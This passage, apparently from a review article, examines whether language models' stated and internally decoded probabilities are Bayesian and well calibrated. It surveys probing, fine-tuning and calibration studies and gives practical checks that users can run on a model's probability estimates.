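The main weakness of a probe is that it may find information the model does not use. If the prompt gives the patient's age and glucose level, the activations probably contain both, and a probe could combine them into a diagnosis that the network never computes. One check is to fit the same kind of classifier to the raw facts in the prompt. If that classifier predicts as well as the probe, the probe may be combining the facts itself. Another check is to shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the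 model's answer changes.

### Decoded and stated probabilities in games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares decoded and stated probabilities in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. In a variant of poker, the hidden information is the other players' cards. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group then tries to identify the player who doesn't know the word.

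The decoded probabilities were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five hidden quantities, all except the secret word. The researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for the secret word, so they measured how closely the activations matched the network's representations of the candidate words.

The exception points to a problem with the comparison. The probes had learned from games with known answers (2,600 for the repeated game), while the models got no such training before stating their probabilities. Suppose a model always gives 0.65 when the correct answer is 0.80, and 0.35 when it is 0.20. Its stated probabilities score badly, but anyone who had seen a few games with known answers could correct them. A fairer test would recalibrate the stated probabilities on the same 2,600 games before comparing them with the probes' estimates.

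The network had still computed something that was not obvious from the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the raw moves and payoffs, and it did no better than chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced, while the probe did much better. For the opponent's probability of playing A, however, the classifier did nearly as well as the probe. That probability is roughly the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A, so a probe could calculate it from a record of the moves.

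Both kinds of probability became less accurate as the inference grew harder. In one version, the prompt stated how often each type of opponent plays A, and the probes for the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type played A at different rates in red and blue rounds, the probes' accuracy fell below 65%.

In the hardest version, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play. Some probes performed almost at chance. Yet when Llama had to choose a move, it picked the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without inferring the type. A poor decoded probability doesn't imply a poor decision, because the model may rely on something the probe doesn't measure.

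The difference between decoded and stated probabilities also doesn't seem to come mainly from instruction training. Versions of Qwen3 trained only to predict text showed this difference in most cases too.

### Updates that shrink over a long game

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities changed correctly after each move. They used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which Imran and colleagues had introduced to measure the correlation between actual and expected updates. The decoded probabilities started with a higher coefficient than the stated ones, but their coefficient fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two games.

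The updates to Llama's decoded probabilities were about the right size in early rounds but also became too small later. In one prompt, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A should therefore multiply the odds of the second type by 2.25, whether it comes in round 3 or round 11.

One possible explanation is that the network tracks the share of A's instead of their number. If the opponent has played A once in two rounds, another A raises the share from 0.50 to 0.67. If the opponent has played A five times in ten rounds, another A raises it only to 0.55. A probability that depended on the share alone would move about a quarter as far in the second case, although the evidence is equally strong.

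In the repeated game, the prompt gives the correct likelihoods, so these small updates are errors. It is less clear that they are errors in the other two games, where the researchers took the likelihoods from the players' token probabilities. The players were also language models, and they always chose their most probable action. Suppose a player assigns probability 0.6 to betting when it holds a high card and 0.4 when it holds a low one. The expected update then uses a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But this player always bets with the high card and never with the low one, so a bet shows that it holds the high card. These likelihoods are misspecified, and a model that departed from them could be more accurate.

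GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, also became less coherent over the repeated game, but more slowly. The researchers could test only the models' stated probabilities, because the companies don't give access to the activations.

### From a probability to a move

To test whether the models used the decoded information, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. They then compared the model's moves with those it made when it faced that opponent. In the repeated game, the shift brought the two sets of moves closer together in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was about 50%.

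The researchers then calculated how much the models could have won. Suppose action A yields 8 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always yields 5. A player who thinks the opponent will play A with probability 0.60 should expect 5.6 from A and choose it. A program that made this calculation with the decoded probabilities outperformed the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own moves closed 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play, while the program would have closed about 97%.

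These figures overstate what the network failed to use. The calculation needs only the opponent's probability of playing A, so a program that counted the opponent's past moves could do nearly as well without looking inside the network. The models' moves also earned less than the best responses to the probabilities the models stated, which is stronger evidence because it involves no probe.

Part of the failure came from Llama's bias toward the label A. Llama often gave the best action a token probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labelled B, even if the decoded probability clearly favoured B. After the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still preferred A. Adding the decoded probability to the prompt reduced this bias and had a larger effect on the models' moves than changing the activations, but it didn't consistently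 raise their winnings.

Following its stated probabilities exactly would have earned the newer GPT-5.4 mini more in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

### Training on a Bayesian's choices

If models fail to use information in their activations, training might teach them to. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) examined two kinds of training, using models and a task from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha et al., 2026). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user, then learns which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has a fixed weight between −1 and 1 for each feature and always prefers the flight with the highest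 weighted sum.

For example, suppose a user's weights are −1 for price, −0.5 for duration and 0 for the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, one flight has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, for a total of −0.65. Another has a price of 0.6 and a duration of 0.3, for a total of −0.75. The user prefers the first because its total is higher. An ideal Bayesian who sees this choice raises the probability of every set of weights that would produce it, then uses expected totals to recommend the next flight.

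Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the Bayesian model's recommendations and another on the flights that users actually preferred. The first copy matched the Bayesian model's recommendations 84% of the time, and the second 69%. Without fine-tuning, Gemma matched them about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

The task is to pick the user's preferred flight, not to agree with a Bayesian. Even the Bayesian picked that flight only 81% of the time in the last round, because four earlier choices don't fully reveal the user's preference weights. But the Bayesian-trained copy also picked the preferred flight more often than the answer-trained copy did, although only the answer-trained copy had trained on the user's preferred flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

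With limited data, the Bayesian's recommendations are easier to learn from than the true answers because they are more predictable, even though the true answers contain no errors. Suppose the evidence so far gives the three flights probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The Bayesian recommends the first flight every time such a case occurs, but the true answer is a different flight in 40% of these cases. In a set of three such cases, one of the other flights would be the most common true answer about a quarter of the time. With unlimited data, the proportions of true answers would match the probabilities, and a model trained to predict those answers should learn the Bayesian's probabilities too.

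### Information that the answer-trained model did not use

Tsvilodub and colleagues next fitted probes to both copies of Gemma to predict the Bayesian's probabilities for the user's weights, rather than the weights themselves. The KL divergence from the Bayesian's probabilities to the decoded ones was 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained copy and 0.40 for the answer-trained copy. Treating all weights as equally probable would give between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. So both copies contained information about the user, and the Bayesian-trained copy contained more.

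A program then took each copy's decoded probabilities and calculated the best flight exactly:

| Training | Agreement with the Bayesian, model's own choice | Agreement with the Bayesian, choice calculated from decoded probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian's recommendations | 84% | 86% |
| True answers | 69% | 78% |

The calculation barely improved on the Bayesian-trained copy's own choices but added 9 points for the answer-trained copy, which contained information about the user that its choices did not reflect. This reduced the difference between the two copies from 15 points to 8. About half the advantage of Bayesian training therefore seems to come from better information about the user, and the rest from better use of it. For Llama, the calculation added 3 points for the Bayesian-trained copy and 10 for the answer-trained copy, much as for Gemma. For Qwen, it added 7 and 6, so Bayesian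 training did not improve Qwen's use of the information.

In cases where a copy's decoded probabilities for the user's weights were closer to the Bayesian's, its token probabilities for the three flights were no closer. One reason may be that many errors about the weights don't affect the choice. If all three flights are nonstop, for example, misjudging the user's attitude to stops makes no difference. The probes may also have decoded the information imperfectly. The researchers fitted other probes to predict the Bayesian's preferences among the three flights, and the accuracy of those probes did correlate with better choices.

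### Changing and swapping beliefs

Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the activations, but used a different method from Sobotka and colleagues. For each feature, they averaged the activations from the 500 cases in which the Bayesian was most confident that the user liked it, and did the same for dislike. They then blended one of these averages into the activations for a new case. If the model relies on this information, its recommendation should change when the Bayesian's would and otherwise stay the same. The score averages the model's accuracy in these two situations, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.50.

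The Bayesian-trained Gemma scored 0.77. The answer-trained copy scored only slightly above 0.50, which suggests that its recommendations depended little on the information the probes found. However, the researchers chose the layers and the strength of the change to suit the Bayesian-trained copy, and other settings might have worked better for the answer-trained one. The Bayesian-trained Qwen also scored close to chance, although it agreed with the Bayesian more often than its answer-trained counterpart did. Bayesian training can therefore improve a model's choices even when this test shows no sign that they depend on the decoded information.

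Swapping the averaged activations between the two copies of Gemma brought both scores to 0.61. The answer-trained copy's score rose, while the Bayesian-trained copy's fell from 0.77. Better information improved the answer-trained copy's score but did not raise it to 0.77, as one would expect if that copy also used the information less well.

Bayes' rule gives the same result whether one updates after each round of evidence or multiplies all the likelihoods together at the end. To study how the network combines the rounds, the researchers also blocked some of its attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier parts of the prompt. When the Bayesian-trained Gemma could pass information only from one round to the next, its agreement with the Bayesian fell from 84% to 56%. Agreement fell only to 68% when it could draw on all the earlier rounds at once.

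Both restrictions did damage, so neither method fully describes the network. The difference was smaller for Llama and Qwen. But if a network mostly gathers its evidence at the end, it doesn't need to store a prior. The probability it outputs when asked for a prior may then play no part in producing its posterior, so we would have no reason to expect the two to agree.

### The martingale property

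Researchers can test whether predictions are Bayesian, without using probes or asking the model for likelihoods, by checking whether the predictions have the martingale property. Predictions have this property if today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's, calculated before any new data arrive. The test applies the law that Yamin and colleagues used in their coherence test to a whole sequence of predictions.

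Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally probable. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.50. If the toss lands heads, the 80% coin becomes more probable, and the probability of heads on the following toss rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it lands tails, the probability falls to 0.32. The average of the two is 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.50, which matches the probability before the toss, as Bayes' rule requires. If a model gave 0.50 before the toss, 0.68 after heads and 0.40 after tails, the average would be 0.54, so its initial 0.50 would be too low to be consistent with its later probabilities.

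Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose a model gives the next patient a 0.60 probability of recovering. It then invents results for several more patients, and the researcher asks for the probability again. Over many such runs, the new answer should still average 0.60, because the invented results contain no new information. On simple artificial data, the models passed the test over short runs, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

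The test is strict because a failure rules out every possible prior, not just the one the model states. It is also lenient, because a model that gives a fair coin a 0.90 probability of heads whatever happens passes perfectly, despite an excess Brier error of 0.16.

A predictor can also pass this test without being Bayesian. Suppose its probability of heads starts at 0.50 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. The first toss takes the probability to 0.55 or 0.45, which average 0.50, and the property holds at every later step too. But a head followed by a tail leaves the probability at 0.495, while a tail followed by a head leaves it at 0.505, even though the order shouldn't matter for a coin whose bias never changes.

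Chlon, Khamis and colleagues made the related claim in *LLMs Are Bayesian, in Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) that language models are Bayesian on average over the possible orders of the data, but not for each particular order. The same predictor illustrates this, since its two answers average exactly 0.50. The average is little help to a user who presents the evidence only once. A user who can shuffle the evidence and ask several times could average the answers to remove the error due to order, but not any error that all the orders share.

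### Making a model's answers settle

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to give each option a probability and then write a long list of answers, each drawn at random according to those probabilities. They could read the token probabilities for the next answer at every point in the list. These probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

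The researchers tried two ways of removing the drift. In one, they asked the question in the normal way several times and put the replies at the start of the list as "seed" answers. In the other, they fine-tuned the model so that its probabilities early in the list matched its probabilities a few answers later. They proved that if the KL divergence between the early and later predictions is at most ε, no option's expected probability can change by more than √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

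Both methods greatly reduced the drift. Their effect on performance was mixed, as the results for Llama on academic, science and everyday questions show. The Brier scores add up the squared errors for all the options, so they run from 0 to 2:

| Method | Accuracy, academic | Accuracy, science | Accuracy, everyday | Brier, academic | Brier, science | Brier, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
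| Asking directly | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 0.563 | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| List of answers | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 0.625 | 0.522 | 0.643 |
| List after five seed answers | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 0.509 | 0.328 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, with five seed answers | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 0.512 | 0.287 | 0.330 |

Settled probabilities are not necessarily better. Without seed answers, the list settled on much worse answers than the model gave when asked directly, and accuracy on everyday questions fell from 78% to 50%.

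The fall in accuracy also shows how far a model's explicit answers can differ from its implicit token probabilities. Llama's instructions were to turn its own probabilities into a list. If it had done so, the most common answer in the list would usually have been the one it favoured when asked directly. Researchers who treated the written list as a readout of the token probabilities would have seriously underestimated this model.

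Fine-tuning combined with seed answers improved Llama's Brier score on all three sets of questions and left accuracy almost unchanged. The academic set has only about 100 questions, so one percentage point of accuracy there is about one question. The same combination slightly worsened the Brier score of a second model, OLMo 3 7B, on the academic and science questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing the drift doesn't guarantee good calibration.

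Llama's gain may also come less from the martingale property than from reduced overconfidence. When asked directly, the model often put nearly all its probability on one option. Five seed answers that disagree could lead it to spread its probability more evenly. Averaging several direct answers might help similarly.

### What the training target contains

In these experiments, training for correct answers seems to make models' probabilities more coherent, but less than training on a Bayesian's choices does. The Gemma model trained on correct answers gave equally good recommendations when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. In Yuan and colleagues' forecasting study, training reduced incoherence even without a reward for coherence. Neither study compared a model's stated posterior with one computed from its own prior and likelihoods, so they don't show whether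 either kind of training would bring those two numbers closer together.

Training on a Bayesian model's choices improved performance on the flight task, not only the form of the answers. But the Bayesian model's assumptions about the users were correct by design. The users chose by a weighted sum of four features, and the model was given the formula and the possible weights. Its likelihoods could not be misspecified, so it had none of the errors that, according to Chen and colleagues, explain why non-Bayesian updates succeed.

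The targets in the other training methods had no such guarantee. Kim and colleagues trained models to match their own later predictions, and Atwell and colleagues trained them to match posteriors computed from their own priors and likelihoods. Neither target contains new information about the world. Such training can make a model use the information it already has more consistently, but if its likelihoods are wrong, it will also learn to repeat the error.

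A Bayesian teacher can go wrong in the same way when its assumptions fail. In one of the flight tests, three of the user's choices were random, but the teacher still treated every choice as evidence about the user's preferences. It picked the user's preferred flight 42% of the time, compared with 81% when all the choices were genuine. The Bayesian-trained models found the preferred flight more often than the answer-trained ones on the two test sets without random choices, but Tsvilodub and colleagues report no such advantage on the two sets with random choices.

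## When a probability stated by a model can be relied on

Developers can choose what to train a model on, but most users can only decide whether to trust the probabilities it states. How accurate a probability needs to be depends on its use. If the probabilities for ten patients are all twice as high as they should be, someone can still use them to decide which patient to see first, because the order is unchanged. But someone who used them to plan hospital beds would set aside about twice as many as needed.

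### Ranking options

Probabilities can be useful for ranking options even if they are inaccurate, as long as better options get higher probabilities. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random numbers and 1 for a perfect ranking, and halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

A model's probabilities can be far too high and still rank problems fairly well by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers excluded 13, some of which others had already solved. For the other 87, the model's stated probability of success averaged 0.617, but it resolved only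 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have had for answering 0.5 every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 of the problems would have done well to choose those, though nine successes are too few to estimate precisely how well the model ranks problems.

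Ranking can fail too. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, reports an AUROC of about 0.5 when the questions became much harder. Recalibration can't repair this, because it changes the numbers but keeps their order. Kim and Kang found that when they supplied the answers, small open models' stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

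A user should also use the same method to get every probability being compared. If one diagnosis has a stated posterior of 0.60 and another has a computed posterior of 0.45, the first may rank higher because the methods differ rather than because the patient is more likely to have it.

### Deciding at a threshold

For a decision at a fixed threshold, calibration matters most near that threshold. Suppose a doctor orders a further test when the probability of disease is above 0.20, because missing a case is four times as bad as testing a healthy patient. The model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.15, but 25 of them are ill. If testing one healthy patient counts as one unit of harm, leaving all 100 untested does 4 × 25 = 100 units, while testing them all does 75. The model's overall calibration error could still be tiny if it gives thousands of other patients a probability of 0.01 and 1%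 of them are ill. A useful check is to collect cases with probabilities just above and below the threshold and count how many are ill.

Round numbers make this harder. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models often use just two or three values for the vast majority of their answers, which leaves most calibration bands nearly empty. If a model uses only 0.30 and 0.40, a user can't tell whether the patients it rates at 0.30 include some with risks below a threshold of 0.33 and others with risks above it. If the model also makes the decision, the sufficiency test can show whether its actions depend on information missing from the number.

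### Calibration in models of 2025 and 2026

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident, which the average doesn't show. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current minimum age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. The true probability came from official life tables.

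| Task | Average stated confidence | True probability or share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Age at death, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Age at death, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| All question sets in the same study | 88% | 79% |
| Open conjectures, from Khaitan and colleagues | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less with difficulty than their accuracy did. Subtracting the average overconfidence of 9 points from every answer would make the answers to easy questions worse. For the 20-year question, it would lower the confidence from 80.5% to 71.5%, further from the correct 92.0%.

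Reasoning models were better calibrated on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. They also gave fewer round numbers. But the two groups differed in other ways, including general ability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by changing only the reasoning effort of GPT-5. On 200 private multiple-choice questions, the model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. More reasoning helped only up to standard effort, and some of the gain may have come from better answers instead of better-calibrated confidence.

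Across the 15 models in that study, Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. However, a model can do worse than this baseline and still be perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25.

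Reasoning may help because it gives a model the chance to express doubt. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) notes that reasoning models often write words such as "maybe" while they work, which other models rarely do. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which concerns whether a particular answer is right. Khaitan and colleagues measured confidence before reasoning, so their result doesn't show how far to trust the model's confidence in a finished proof.

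The wording of the request also matters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the request for confidence, using different scales and terms such as "probability" and "certainty". Varying this request gave a stability score of 0.913, compared with 0.986 for varying other parts of the prompt. In *Look It Up* (2025), two wordings gave confidence scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. That is more reassuring for ranking answers than for applying a threshold, because the correlation would be just as high if one wording added 10 points to every score.

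Developers publish little that would help a user judge when to rely on a probability stated by a model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Some developers instead report how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 on a test of factual knowledge, but also 6% more hallucinations. It also describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

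Results from other models are just as mixed. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI measured a fall in hallucinations from 12.2% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article, reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but 15th for avoiding hallucinations. These figures reflect how much a model knows and how readily it abstains, but they don't measure calibration.

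### Feeding the number into a calculation

When a user adds up many probabilities, random errors largely cancel but a shared bias does not. The 87 probabilities from Khaitan and colleagues add up to about 54 resolved conjectures, six times the actual number. Multiplying probabilities can be worse because the bias compounds. If a plan has five independent steps and the model gives each a 0.90 chance of success when the true chance is 0.80, the plan's estimated chance of success is 0.59 instead of 0.33. A user can detect this bias by comparing the average stated probability with the share of successes, but only when the outcomes are known.

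Incoherence matters here even if each probability looks reasonable by itself. Among 1,000 patients, the model's prior of 0.10 implies that 100 are ill, but posteriors of 0.60 with the finding and 0.027 without it imply 176. A hospital planning its beds would get a different total depending on whether it used the prior or the posteriors. Adjusting the probabilities to make them coherent would make the two totals agree but wouldn't show which one was right.

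### Combining the number with new evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so a user who wants to add new evidence needs the odds to be right. Small differences in probability therefore matter near 0 and 1. Suppose a new test result is ten times as probable if the patient is healthy as if the patient is ill. It reduces a 0.99 probability of illness to 0.91, but it reduces 0.90 to 0.47. The Brier score is a poor way to find this error, because stating 0.99 when 0.90 is correct adds only 0.008 to the expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is more sensitive, and its expected value rises by 0.14 nats.

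The user also has to know which evidence the number includes. A stated posterior of 0.60 should already reflect the patient's finding. Multiplying its odds by the finding's likelihood ratio of 4 would count the finding twice and raise the probability to 0.86. The user can remove the finding from the prompt and ask again to see how much it contributed.

Even correct odds don't show how the model will respond to the next piece of text. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 995 factual questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Measured by repeated sampling, its confidence in those answers would be 100%. When the researchers added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In the paper's example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, then switched to Jacob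 Palis after other speakers agreed on Palis.

Other people's opinions can be legitimate evidence. But Xu and colleagues found that the model could also be misled by true statements about the wrong person, which didn't contradict the correct answer. The fall to 33.8% was unusually large; in their main tests, models typically kept most of their accuracy after a single piece of interference.

The researchers asked about eight related facts per question, on average, to find out which answers would hold up. Their neighbour-consistency score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If the model always answers the main question correctly and answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60.

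They then compared the 35% of questions with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest, using only questions that the models had always answered correctly. Under pressure from other speakers, four models lost 11% to 19% of their accuracy on the high-scoring questions and 23% to 29% on the low-scoring ones. Asking a model to reconsider its answer reduced the loss in nearly every test. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, and for one model it increased the loss on low-scoring questions from 26% to 32%.

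A user can't calculate the score without correct answers to the related questions. The user can still ask the model about related facts and check whether the answers are consistent, or add a true but irrelevant sentence to the prompt and see whether the probability changes. If the model's 0.60 for the patient drops to 0.35 when the prompt mentions an unrelated illness, the 0.60 is a poor starting point for any further update.

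### Choosing a posterior with 200 labelled cases

A user with known outcomes can compare the stated and computed posteriors directly. Suppose there are 200 patients, and the user has both posteriors and the diagnosis for each. With s for the stated posterior, c for the computed one and y for the outcome (1 if ill, 0 if healthy), the difference for one patient is:

(s − y)² − (c − y)²

A positive difference means the computed posterior did better. Suppose the 200 differences average 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15 / √200 = 0.0106, and the 95% interval is 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.0106, or about 0.009 to 0.051. The whole interval is above zero, so the computed posterior is a better choice than the stated one for patients like these.

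Subtracting the two scores patient by patient matters because some patients are hard to predict by any method, and the subtraction removes much of this shared variation. If each method's squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the user treated the two sets as coming from different patients, the interval would run from −0.019 to 0.079. Because that interval includes zero, the same 200 patients would seem too few to show which method predicts better.

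The user should also score the average of the two posteriors. If the stated posteriors score 0.171, the computed ones score 0.141 and the average squared gap between them is 0.040, the averaged posteriors score 0.156 − 0.040 / 4 = 0.146, where 0.156 is the mean of the two scores. This is better than the stated posteriors' score and slightly worse than the computed ones'. With the same two scores, averaging would beat both methods if the average squared gap were above 0.060, twice the difference between the scores. This could happen if the two methods made very different mistakes.

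Here the average is worse than the computed posterior by 0.005. If those paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.075, the interval for the average difference is −0.005 to 0.015, so 200 cases are too few to tell which is better. A user could reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as cost.

The interval assumes independent cases, and 200 records from 20 patients contain much less information than one record from each of 200 patients. The comparison can also penalise probabilities for an error that is easy to correct. If the stated posteriors are merely too extreme, the user can recalibrate both sets on half the cases and compare them on the other half.

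### When the cases change

The 200 cases show which posterior was better for the population they came from. If the model's likelihoods are correct, its stated 0.60 is right for a specialist clinic where 27% of patients are ill, while the computed 0.31 is right for general screening, where 10% are ill, even though the model and the test are the same.

A few new labels may be enough to repair calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes work by Li and Yang in which about 50 labelled examples from the new population restored most of the lost calibration. Their method adjusts the probabilities but keeps their ranking, so it depends on the ranking still being right for the new population. This would not be true of the biomedical questions with an AUROC near 0.5, where the ranking is close to random.

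Fifty cases are less useful for choosing between two posteriors. With the same average difference of 0.03 and standard deviation of 0.15, the interval would be −0.012 to 0.072. The user could correct an obvious bias with those cases but would still not know which posterior was better.

### Checking a number without labels

Suppose the user has no outcomes, only the patient's prior of 0.10, likelihoods of 0.80 for sick people and 0.20 for healthy people, and a stated posterior of 0.60. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.31 from the prior and likelihoods. The first step is to ask the model each question about ten times in separate conversations. If the stated posterior ranges from 0.25 to 0.70, the conflict with 0.31 may be noise. If it stays between 0.55 and 0.65, and the likelihood for healthy people stays between 0.15 and 0.25, the conflict is persistent, because changing only that likelihood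 gives computed posteriors between 0.26 and 0.37.

The user should then reverse the order of the questions, since some models' answers depend on it, and ask for all the parts in one conversation. If the model repeats its prior and likelihoods but now gives 0.31, it may just have done the arithmetic, so its answer isn't new evidence for 0.31. If it keeps 0.60 and lowers its estimate for healthy people from 0.20 to 0.06, that estimate is worth checking, although the model may have changed it only to make the numbers fit.

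A short calculation narrows the search. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, for Bayes' rule to give 0.60:

| Input | Model's answer | Value that would give 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of disease | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Probability of the finding in the ill | 0.80 | None |
| Probability of the finding in the healthy | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Changing the second input cannot resolve the conflict, because the posterior would be only 0.36 even if every ill patient had the finding. The user should therefore first check the prior and the estimate of how often healthy people have the finding.

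The prior or the rate of the finding in healthy people may have a published value. Suppose a study of the test detected the finding in 10 of 200 healthy people, or 5%. That rate gives a computed posterior of 0.64, close to the stated 0.60. The study is small, and its 95% interval for the rate is about 2.7% to 9.0%, which gives posteriors from 0.76 down to 0.50. These are all well above the 0.31 computed with the model's rate of 0.20, so that rate was probably wrong. If the study had instead found a rate of 20%, the user would check the prior by asking whether this patient came from general screening or from a clinic where 27% are ill.

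A published rate may come from the wrong group of people. If the patient came in with symptoms, the user needs to know how often the finding appears in people who went to a doctor with similar symptoms but turned out not to have the disease. Healthy volunteers may show it less often.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method for large numbers of questions that uses agreement between repeated answers in place of labels. When the researchers changed the language of the questions between calibration and testing, the method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. The change also removed the method's mathematical guarantee, so it may not perform as well after other changes.

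### How a conflict should affect confidence

If none of these checks resolves the conflict between 0.60 and 0.31, the user should be less sure what share of such patients are ill. At least one of the model's four answers is wrong, and in Potash's experiments larger disagreements tended to go with larger errors. But coherence alone gives no reason to reject the 0.60 rather than one of the other numbers.

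A user who gives the two posteriors equal weight would use about 0.45 for this patient and treat anything from 0.31 to 0.60 as plausible. Being less sure is not a reason to move the probability to 0.50. The range may be too narrow, since the true share could be 0.64 or higher. The uncertainty matters if it could change the decision. Here it could, because the threshold of 0.33 falls inside the range, so a published rate is worth looking up before choosing.

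A model's stated probabilities can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. The same misconception could have produced both the likelihood and the posterior, or the model could have calculated one from the other. Agreement is better evidence when the numbers come from separate sources, such as the model's direct judgement and a calculation from published rates.

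### Explaining a decision to someone who must check it

When a doctor, auditor or judge has to check a decision before anyone acts on it, the model's explanation needs to contain the reasons that produced the number. A fluent explanation can leave those reasons out even when the number is accurate. To test the explanation, the checker can repeat the calculation, then change one input and see whether the model's answer changes as it should if the explanation is correct. For instance, if the model attributes its posterior to the four numbers in the disease example, changing the rate in healthy people from 20% to 5% should raise the posterior substantially. If the answer stays at 0.60, the model probably didn't produce it in the way the explanation describes.

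People need such checks because they respond to how confident a model sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that users tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check correct ones that sound hesitant. If a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check.

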